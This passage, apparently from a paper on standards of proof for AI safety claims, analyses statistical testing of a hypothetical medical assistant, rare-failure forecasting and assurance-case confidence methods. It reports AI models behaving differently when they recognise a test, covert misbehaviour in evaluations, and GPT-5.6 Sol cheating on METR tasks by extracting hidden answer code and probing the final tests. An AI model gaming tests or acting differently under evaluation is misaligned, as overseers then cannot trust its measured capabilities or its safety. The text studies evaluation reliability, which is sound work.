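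But this does not solve the original puzzle. In a later version, Cohen has the organisers pick one person at random from the seats, which removes the suspicion that they chose someone from an unusual group. Thomson has Red Cab admit that the mix of cabs where the crash happened was the same, which removes a similar doubt that there might have been more green cabs there. Enoch and colleagues set the issue aside because it also affects witnesses. A witness's 70 per cent reliability is also a frequency in some group of sightings.

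An audience therefore needs some reason to think that A is not typical of the crowd. If it accepted the undercutter merely because A belongs to other groups, it would have to reject nearly every argument from past experience. As with e1, who has to provide the reason depends on whether the audience treats the point as an exception or a premise.

### Statistical evidence of safety

The exception e1, that the test conversations are unlike real ones, is an undercutter about the choice of reference group. If it holds, the board reviewing the medical assistant M has measured a frequency in the wrong group of conversations. But the claim S is about a frequency, so the board need not infer anything about one conversation from a figure for many. Thomson's requirement is also easy to satisfy here, because the way M works would explain both its clean test results and good advice to patients. Even c1,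 the argument from the earlier model's failures, has a causal link to M, because a weak filter would explain dangerous answers from both models.

A claim that a particular deployment will not end in catastrophe is more like the claim against Joe. Suppose a hospital wants to use M, and the only evidence is that 99 of the 100 other hospitals that have used similar assistants had no catastrophe. Their record would be the same if this hospital were about to have a catastrophe, so the evidence is not sensitive. It is less clear whether the evidence provides normic support. Investigators expect to find the cause of any serious accident, but another catastrophe would not be abnormal given a record of one in 100.

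There are good reasons to think the worry about statistics applies to neither claim. When a court predicts that someone will commit a crime, as in the preventive sanctions Jellema discussed, a mistake wrongs that person. If the board wrongly refuses M, it may deprive patients of something useful, but it does not punish an innocent party. Enoch and colleagues suggest that statistics may not even seem suspicious when people are taking precautions against harm. For example, a person doesn't need evidence about a particular sandwich to avoid a deli with a questionable record. A board that ignored good statistics would also make more mistakes that harm patients.

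However, releasing a system differs from taking a precaution because it exposes people to a risk, and Thomson's account explains why those people might have a complaint. If the board declares M safe, patients rely on its word as Bert relied on Alfred's, and the board may have only odds to support it. She also held, much like Rudner, that the duty to check grows with the harm a mistake would do. If the risk is a catastrophe, the board would have to examine how this hospital plans to use M.

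Thomson's account also leaves the board the honest alternative of claiming only what the evidence supports. S does this because it states an upper limit on the rate of dangerous advice without ruling such advice out. At a rate just under the limit, a million conversations would produce nearly 100 dangerous answers. Patients can take that into account only if they are told the figure and can refuse to use M.

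The argument from incentives applies to safety more directly. If regulators approved each medical assistant based on the record of medical assistants in general, M's developer would gain little by making M safer, just as John gains little by buying a ticket. Tests of M itself avoid this problem because their results depend on what the developer has done. The board can therefore accept statistical evidence but insist that it come from tests of M.

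Cohen's objection to treating proof as a bet points to another difference between the two claims. He argued that people can bet sensibly only on something they can later find out by other means, such as the result of a horse race. No one can find out later whether A paid. The board can monitor M after release, count the dangerous answers and withdraw M if there are too many, so it can correct a mistake about S. Monitoring helps much less with a catastrophe, because the harm would have happened by the time the board learned of its mistake. For that claim, the board has more reason to ask for evidence about the particular deployment before it begins.

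## How much a run of successful tests can support

Argument a1 rests on tests of M itself, in which 30,000 conversations produced no dangerous answer. To judge S, the board needs to know how low a rate of dangerous answers that result supports.

### The number of clean tests

Suppose that every test conversation has the same probability p of producing a dangerous answer, and that the conversations are independent. One conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, so n conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The board wants a test that a system at or above the limit would rarely pass. If "rarely" means at most 5 per cent of the time, then:

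- (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05)
- n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality reverses in the last line because ln(1 − p) is negative. For S, p is 0.0001 and n must be at least 29,956, so the developer's 30,000 clean conversations are just enough. When p is small, the required n is close to 3/p, so a limit of 1 in a million would need about 3 million clean conversations.

A single failure is expensive. The board then has to add the probability of exactly one dangerous answer to the probability of none, and the total must still be at most 5 per cent:

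| Dangerous answers in the test | Conversations needed to support S |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | about 77,500 |

The developer has to choose a row in advance. Suppose it plans to stop after 30,000 tests if none fail, but to continue to 47,400 if one does. A system exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

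Safe systems will also often fail this test. If M's true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 conversations without a dangerous answer. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 585,000. A developer whose system only just meets the limit will usually fail to prove it, which is a mild form of the worry in *Addington* about standards that nobody can meet.

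### What 95 per cent confidence means

After 30,000 conversations without a failure, the board can claim 95 per cent confidence in S, but this does not mean that S has a probability of 0.95. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that, in the classical sense, the figure means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. It describes how well the test catches bad systems, much as a significance level does. The threshold of 0.9 that followed from the board's costs of error applies to the probability of S, not to this confidence level.

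The chance that a bad system passes a test can be very different from the chance that a system that passed is bad. Suppose there are 10,000 AI medical assistants, of which 100 have a failure rate of 1 in a million conversations and the other 9,900 are just over the limit of 1 in 10,000. About 97 of the good assistants would complete a test of 30,000 conversations without a failure, and so would about 493 of the bad ones. An assistant that passed would have only a 16 per cent chance of being good, even though the test rejects about 95 per cent of the bad ones.

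A Bayesian calculation gives the probability of S directly, but it requires a probability distribution over the possible rates before the test. One common choice treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Zhao and colleagues point out that this choice requires almost exactly as many tests as the classical formula, which makes the two kinds of confidence easy to confuse. This distribution is a strange starting point for M because it gives S a probability of 1 in 10,000 before the first test.

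Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, modelled an observer who starts out completely ignorant of a program's failure rate and watches it run without failure for a time t₀. For this observer, the probability that the program will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. If the board began equally ignorant about M, then after 30,000 clean conversations it would put the probability of at least one dangerous answer in the next 30,000 at one half.

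### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few people can honestly state a full probability distribution for a failure rate, but they may be able to defend a more limited claim, such as being 80 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial belief like this. Many distributions fit that belief, and the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion given the test results.

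The assessor states a goal ε, a rate well below the limit p that the developer tried to achieve, and a probability θ that the developer achieved it. When no test fails, the worst case puts the probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p. Systems much worse than p would probably have failed during the test, so those just above the limit are the hardest to catch. The probability that the rate is within the limit is then at least:

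θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose M's developer aimed for a rate of 1 in a million. The result depends heavily on how much the board trusted it to succeed:

| θ, before the tests | Minimum probability of S after 30,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.994 | about 7,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.951 | about 29,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | about 51,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | about 76,200 |

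With θ at 0.5 or above, S passes the board's threshold of 0.9. With θ at 0.1 it fails on the same evidence.

Zhao and colleagues applied conservative inference to self-driving cars. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical formula requires 275 million miles without a death. Conservative inference requires 69 million if the assessor was 90 per cent sure beforehand that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if she was only 10 per cent sure. A death during testing raises the requirement. For a limit of about four deaths per billion miles, one death raises it to 3.88 billion miles even with 90 per cent prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian who started with all rates equally likely.

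So θ needs a separate justification. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify without machine learning, such as one that stops the vehicle. M's filter might have served the same purpose, but according to c1, an earlier model with the same filter gave dangerous answers. In the Carneades system, c1 is weighed against a1 as a separate argument. Here it also lowers θ, so the 30,000 conversations can establish less.

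A developer might instead point to its record with earlier systems. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n previous uses. Someone who began with no opinion about the method should expect the next use to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify a θ of 0.9 this way, M's developer would need eight earlier systems that had all met an equally strict goal, and the board would have to regard M as similar to them. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

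In a December 2025 mailing-list discussion headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a co-author of the work on cars defended using prior confidence, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. But he conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Rates too low to test

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models existed. Aviation authorities wanted critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to observe such a rate. If a system had a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

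Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reached a similar conclusion for cars. Demonstrating their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which the test fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched sets a limit of 1 catastrophe in 10 million years per system. By the same arithmetic, establishing that limit from experience alone, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 30 million system-years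 without a catastrophe.

S is far less demanding, and a conversation with M takes seconds, so even 3 million tests may be practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible. They thought other doubts then became more important, such as whether testers could trust the test equipment and the method for judging whether each output was correct.

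The second doubt matters for M because someone or something has to recognise a dangerous answer. If the developer's graders notice 80 per cent of such answers, 30,000 conversations with no reported danger support a limit of only about 1 in 8,000, and S would need about 37,400 conversations.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened

A conversation with no dangerous answer counts as a zero in these calculations, however close M came to giving one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how close models came in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal many times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues estimated how often each question would produce the harmful answer, and called this its elicitation probability.

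Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous question in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in questions, the most dangerous question in 10,000 has a probability of about 1 in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could therefore forecast harmful answers from a test of a thousand questions that produced none. In practice, Jones and colleagues transform the probabilities so that this pattern becomes a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest values, and extend it.

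They tried this on questions designed to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than only the highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time. The forecasts also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

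The method extends the reach of a test by up to a thousand times, the most that Jones and colleagues could check. But a factor of ten is a wide margin of error. If M's developer forecast a rate of 1 in 50,000 and the true rate were ten times higher, at 1 in 5,000, S would be false.

Estimating the probabilities by asking each question over and over is slow. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a faster method, which alters a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples from the copy, and then corrects for how much more likely the alteration made each answer. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a single question, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way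 to estimate the probability of individual rare events and suggests using the results in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

Better estimates for each question do not help if the test set contains the wrong questions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested this kind of forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was lower than the highest score in the deployment sample. The paper explains that such forecasts can fail when the test set lacks a rare kind of question that people ask in real use.

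### What undercuts the inference

Exception e1 is this possibility, that the test conversations are unlike real ones. Suppose 1 per cent of patients ask about combinations of medicines that the tests left out, and M answers 2 per cent of those questions dangerously. M's overall rate of dangerous answers is then at least 1 in 5,000, twice the limit, however many tests it passes on other subjects.

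Zhao and colleagues include this doubt in the calculation instead of treating e1 as simply true or false. They consider a car tested in one city and used in another, and let φ be the probability that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. For M, the tests correspond to the first city and real use to the second. With θ and φ both at 0.9, the minimum probability of S after 30,000 clean tests falls from 0.994 to 0.88, just below the board's threshold. More test conversations cannot raise it above 0.89, because they do not reduce the doubt about whether they resemble real ones. About 2,000 clean conversations with real patients would bring it to 0.9, so a small supervised trial could raise the minimum more than any amount of further testing.

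An extremely long clean run can even count against the claim. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. If M failed in 1 in a million test conversations, 3 million of them would probably produce at least one failure. A record with no failures therefore makes it more likely that the tests are much easier than real use, and the minimum probability of S falls to 0.28.

The tests may also not be independent. If the developer made its 30,000 conversations by rewording 300 scripts 100 times each, and M handles all versions of a script alike, the developer has in effect run only 300 tests, which support a limit of about 1 in 100. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites recent extensions of the conservative method to tests whose results may be correlated.

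Some users look for failures deliberately. If a question has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a dangerous answer, a user who asks it 500 times will almost certainly get one, and can then tell others which question to ask. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their questions to the model's replies. The clinicians' 200 hours of trying to provoke M are relevant here, but they can't be converted into a failure rate, and a determined patient could spend longer trying.

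Littlewood and Strigini warn that repairing a program may introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and they see no way to rule this out except another long run without failure. The board should therefore count only the tests of the current version of M, unless it has reason to think that this version is no worse than the earlier ones. It should also ask about earlier runs. Suppose a developer's repairs achieve nothing and every version stays exactly at the limit. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of a clean run, so by the fourteenth the developer has probably had one. If the developer reports only that run, the board will see 30,000 clean conversations and won't know about the earlier failures.

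A language model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which is an undercutter that the older engineers did not face. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a way to measure how well models recognise tests, notes that the error can go in either direction, since a model may behave well because people are watching, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. If M recognised nine tests out of ten and was always careful in those, only 3,000 of the 30,000 conversations would be informative, and they would support a limit of about 1 in 1,000. If it recognised every test, the clean run would establish nothing about its behaviour with patients.

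Recognising a test invalidates the result only if the model also acts differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, distinguishes recognising a test from changing behaviour, and reacting to the test from reacting to the format of the prompt. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experimental evidence that awareness can change behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models, saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being tested. A board member who raises this possibility about M therefore has some evidence to support her, though she would still need some sign that M itself behaves this way.

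### A trial with no significant difference

Developers often need to support another kind of negative claim, that a model gives people no material uplift, meaning no important increase in their ability to do something dangerous. The largest public trial of this in a biology laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off.

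Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real one. According to Hong and colleagues, if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time and missed it the other 64 per cent. By contrast, an assistant that exceeded M's limit would pass its test at most 5 per cent of the time.

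Other results favoured the models. Participants who had them did better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent), and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of them reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability of some increase.

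Whether the claim of "no material uplift" meets a standard of proof on this record depends on how large an increase counts as material. The table uses the pooled estimate and the average thresholds of 55, 75 and 90 per cent that federal judges gave in McCauliff's survey. The first and last probabilities follow from the reported figures. The others are approximations that assume the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed.

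| Smallest increase that counts as material | Probability that the true effect is smaller | Highest of the three standards met |
|---|---|---|
| any increase | 0.145 | none |
| 1.25 times | about 0.37 | none |
| 1.5 times | about 0.59 | preponderance |
| 2 times | about 0.87 | clear and convincing |
| 2.62 times | 0.975 | beyond reasonable doubt |

If any increase is material, the claim that there is material uplift has clear and convincing support. In the Carneades system, "no material uplift" would meet the scintilla standard, since the main result is an argument for it, but it would not be dialectically valid while the evidence of faster progress counted against it. This trial could not rule out a doubling, in the language OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex.

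The table is only as reliable as the pooled analysis, and a board should define "material" in advance, along with its thresholds. The probabilities are for a typical single task, not the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Their participants were novices, some of whom hardly used the models, and newer models and tools have appeared since. For a 2026 model, the trial is evidence about an earlier system, as c1 is for M.

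### One set of tests, three results

Scoring can matter more than the number of tests. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and elsewhere it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check. METR calculated the result in three ways:

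| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR usually uses the first rule, but it did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which were already few. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

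Suppose that a regulator would release Sol only if its time horizon was below 40 hours, and that we read the intervals as probabilities. The claim that Sol is below the limit would be beyond reasonable doubt under the first rule but would fail even the preponderance standard under the second, although Sol did the same things in both cases. Counting cheating as failure, as the first rule does, is cautious for a customer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do, but lenient for someone who has to show that a model is not too capable, since breaking into a test also takes skill. Zhao and colleagues warn more generally that an assumption that is conservative for one measure can be dangerously optimistic for another.

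METR still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, neither of which depended on how METR scored the cheating. It was also reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But METR had observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation, and said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. It added that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour, and that they do not normally get this access before a release.

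## How assurance engineers decide that doubts have been answered

Running more test conversations cannot settle whether M's tests resemble real use or whether M recognises them as tests. Assurance engineers, who build and review safety cases, therefore also search for doubts like these and try to answer each one, much as Carneades wanted a person to test an impression before relying on it. They have had to work out how to record their progress and when to stop.

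### Counting eliminated doubts

In eliminative argumentation, people may rely on a claim only to the extent that they have eliminated the reasons for doubting it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* tells engineers to look for three kinds of doubt, called defeaters: rebuttals of a claim, undercutters of an inference, and undermining defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence is invalid.

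Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. As evidence, experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and the logs show no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues list six doubts that would make this evidence worthless if they were true. The experts may have reviewed an old design or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, or they may cover too few trials, untypical users or untypical conditions. The engineers in the example have eliminated the first four doubts, so they report their confidence as 4|6, read as "four out of six". The remaining two, about untypical users and conditions, closely resemble e1, the possibility that M's test conversations are unlike real ones.

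The figure 4|6 means that engineers have eliminated four of six doubts, not that the claim has a probability of two thirds. Goodenough and colleagues took the idea from the kind of probability that L. Jonathan Cohen proposed for legal proof. They call this kind Baconian, after Francis Bacon, who first proposed learning by elimination, and the ordinary kind Pascalian. A claim with a Baconian probability of 0|6 may well be true, because nobody has eliminated any of the six doubts yet, whereas a Pascalian probability of 0 means that a claim is never true.

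This method gives a claim credit for surviving objections, which the Carneades system did not. Under this method, a successful test result, such as a clean log, adds to confidence only once someone explains which doubt it eliminates.

A short list of doubts about S, the claim about M's rate of dangerous advice, might contain five. Three have already come up: c1 (the earlier model's failures), e1, and e2 (that the clinicians did not know how patients phrase their questions). The other two are that the developer's graders missed some dangerous answers and that the developer tested an earlier version of M.

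If the board eliminated the last two, its confidence in S would be 2|5. If it had instead divided the doubt about the graders into six, one for each group of medicines, the count would be 7|10 with the same evidence.

Goodenough and colleagues partly answer this by saying that the total matters less than the doubts that remain, which are c1, e1 and e2 on either list. But the number remaining does not show how serious they are. If the board had eliminated nine of ten doubts, it could ignore the tenth if that doubt concerned a spelling mistake in the test records, but it still could not rely on the 30,000 test conversations if the tenth was e1.

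The count also leaves out doubts that nobody has listed. A developer that stops looking after answering ten doubts can report 10|10, while one that keeps looking and finds two more it cannot answer must report 10|12. The second developer knows more about its system but has the worse figure. A board that rewarded better figures would therefore discourage developers from looking for more doubts, so it should read the list and ask who compiled it.

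### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for an indefeasible justification, meaning that the reviewers have dealt with every doubt they identified and that no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. The method separates the reasoning in a safety case from the weighing of its evidence.

The reasoning should be deductive wherever possible, so that the sub-claims together guarantee the claim above them. This usually requires an extra premise, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a side claim. For example, the sub-claims might be that the test procedure is sound, the method for judging the results is sound, and the engineers tested the actual software. These guarantee that the testing as a whole is sound only with a side claim that nothing else could have gone wrong, and this side claim needs its own evidence. If engineers cannot yet supply a side claim,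 they can insert a "something missing here" claim as a reminder of the gap.

The test conversations support S only if M behaves in use as it did in the tests, which the developer must state as a side claim. Assurance 2.0 thus treats e1 as a challenge to a stated premise rather than as an exception, so the developer has to support that premise before anyone objects.

Deduction cannot show that the evidence at the bottom of the case is good enough, so reviewers have to weigh it. Bloomfield and Rushby do not want them to consider only how probable a claim is given the evidence, because a claim may have been just as probable beforehand. They also ask how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from its denial. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this idea while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good measured the weight of evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood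 ratio. Another measure, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, runs from −1 to 1. If e is the evidence and c the claim, it is:

[P(e given c) − P(e given not-c)] / [P(e given c) + P(e given not-c)]

To apply it to M's 30,000 clean conversations, suppose that M's rate is 1 in a million if S is true and just over 1 in 10,000 if S is false. With realistic tests, the chance of a clean run is then 0.97 or 0.05, and the measure is 0.92/1.02, or about 0.90. Now suppose the tests are so easy that M would have a 0.97 chance of a clean run in either case. The measure falls to 0:

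| The tests | Clean run if S is true | Clean run if S is false | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| realistic | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| equally likely to be realistic or too easy | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| too easy | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

A board that had given S a probability of 0.95 before the easy tests would still give it 0.95 afterwards, although it had learned nothing from them. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers into such formulas and prefer judgements like "low" or "high". In their example, engineers had thoroughly checked the method for judging test results, but on the previous version of the system. Because the requirements had since changed, Bloomfield and Rushby gave this apparently strong evidence no weight until someone showed that it still applied.

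The search for defeaters is part of the case, and engineers document it as they document hazards. One way to search is to write a countercase, a safety case arguing that the top claim is false. The board member who put forward c1 has begun one for M. To answer a defeater, the developer must show that it does not hold, or change the system or the argument so that it no longer matters.

Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers accept the doubts that remain as residual doubts, but only after examining each one and consciously deciding that it is tolerable. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they tighten this condition by requiring reviewers to show that the risk from a residual doubt is negligible.

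### What "indefeasible" can mean

No finite review can make a justification literally indefeasible, since someone may always discover something new. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that certainty is impossible. In 2020 they proposed that a case is indefeasible if reviewers know about its residual doubts and have examined and decided on each one. In 2025 they added that the world is uncertain, that evidence is never quite conclusive, and that reducing either uncertainty costs money. Reviewers therefore have to set a threshold at which further confidence is no longer worth its cost.

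This answer makes the demand achievable, but it also changes what "indefeasible" means. An indefeasible justification is ordinarily one that no further fact could overturn, but in Assurance 2.0 it is one that competent people, after a thorough search, do not expect any credible fact to overturn. "Thoroughly tested and so far unrebutted" would describe it more accurately. A European naturalist who had searched every lake on the continent might have had that kind of justification for believing that all swans are white. Bloomfield and Rushby also wrote in 2020 that indefeasibility is lost when "there may be doubts that we do not know about", which is true of every review unless "may" excludes remote possibilities. The result therefore depends heavily on which possibilities the reviewers find credible, and they can misjudge this most easily with a new kind of system.

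### Assurance 2.0 for a frontier AI system

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a published argument that an AI system would not increase the risk of cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues criticised the same argument for attaching evidence directly to the claim of no risk from novel attacks. Barrett and colleagues supplied part of the missing reasoning between the evidence and the claim by inventing an argument that the developer would take the system offline within seven days of a novel attack. The developer would take up to one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. A side claim states that there would be no delay between these stages.

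In Assurance 2.0, engineers judge the argument by natural language deductivism, a standard for informal reasoning. A safety case is sound by this standard if every deductive step is valid and every inductive step, such as one from evidence to a claim, passes a threshold of probability or credibility set in advance. Each inductive step thus has its own standard of proof. Once the evidence passes, reviewers treat the claim it supports as true in the rest of the argument. As in the Carneades system, any doubt that remains about a premise does not carry over to the conclusions drawn from it. Barrett and colleagues found that Bloomfield and Rushby give no value for the threshold, presumably because it depends on the system and the stakes.

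Two defeaters challenge the seven-day argument. Past attacks have gone undetected for weeks, and managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown protocol even if it worked in a drill. While either defeater is unresolved, every claim that depends on the step it challenges, including the top claim, counts as unsupported, even if all the other steps are sound.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker should be. They gave the seven elements of the argument illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. The product was about 0.17. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and allows for dependence between them, gave 0. For this fragment to reach 0.95, each element would need a probability of about 0.993, because doubts accumulate across the elements as they do across a chain of ten premises. They thought such figures would be very hard to justify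 when the elements include predictions about novel attacks and executives' behaviour, and a full safety case would need even higher ones.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that a numerical confidence in the top claim is too unreliable to use as an absolute value and is most useful for comparisons. In their example, answering the doubt about detection would raise that confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while answering the doubt about shutdown would raise it only to 0.20. A team with little time could therefore start with detection. For the decision itself, they thought it more realistic to aim for a detailed understanding of the risks, shared by the developer and the regulator.

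The calculation also penalises thoroughness, because each further claim that is less than certain lowers the result, even if the developer added it to make a hidden assumption explicit. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either method for general use. Their new method distinguishes, for example, between sub-claims that address different dangers and sub-claims that address the same danger in different ways. When sub-claims address the same danger, a second source of support can raise confidence.

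### The case against calculated confidence

Other methods have the same trouble. In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, six used theories that represent ignorance separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. Most of the proposers had offered a single example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples, keeping similar weights and rules, and got implausible results from nine of the twelve proposals. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce and one had an unsuitable example.

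One of their counter-examples concerns a system with 21 hazards. The conclusion is that the developer has eliminated or sufficiently reduced them all, and the proposed technique calculates how well the evidence supports it:

| Evidence | Calculated support |
|---|---|
| good for most hazards | 0.801 |
| the same, but the system's operating history counts strongly against it | 0.777 |
| the same as the first, but the proof for one hazard is almost worthless | 0.765 |
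| the same as the third, but with 19 other hazards described as one | 0.079 |

In the second and third cases, the technique rates the argument as acceptable despite a serious problem, because the other evidence is good. In a real review, either problem should prompt an investigation. The last two cases describe the same system with the same evidence, but the result drops sharply because the hazards are divided differently. The count of eliminated doubts had a similar weakness when the board split one doubt into six.

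Another technique calculated confidence that a system was safe partly from confidence that its engineers had identified all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the hazard identification from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. Someone who completely distrusted the search for hazards would be unlikely to have that much confidence in the system. A third technique scored two people on whether they had worked independently, attended the relevant meetings and had a record of their competence. Two engineers could score very highly even if their records showed that they were incompetent.

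Bloomfield and Rushby have a good reply to the cases of hidden problems. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers check the argument and resolve its defeaters before anyone calculates a number, so the bad operating history would stop the review before the calculation. They also say that their 2025 method avoids the counter-examples. But avoiding known errors does not show that a method's results are accurate. Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on those who propose a technique, and they suggest three tests. Different analysts should get similar results from the same argument, acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar results, and systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents. The last test will be difficult to apply to frontier AI, because there are few comparable systems and their record is short.

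In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of calculated confidence and only one had a positive view. A board can still use the calculations to find the weakest part of a case, but a high final number gives it little reason to release a system.

### When to stop looking

Goodenough and colleagues stop refining a doubt when they judge that no further doubt about it would be credible. This approach is sensible, but the judgement is hard for an outsider to check, and a developer with a deadline may reach it too early. A board could instead set a stopping rule beforehand, based on time spent, agreement among reviewers, or how often reviewers still find new doubts.

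A rule based on time or effort is the easiest to enforce. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, comes close to such a rule. Rushby (2017) notes that it sets 71 objectives for the most critical of the four software levels he lists and 26 for the least critical. People independent of the developers must check 33 of the 71 objectives but only 5 of the 26. This matches the amount of checking to the stakes, as Carneades advised, and developers cannot skip the work because they feel confident. But the effort can be misdirected. If e2 holds, M's clinicians asked the wrong questions during the 200 hours they spent looking for dangerous answers.

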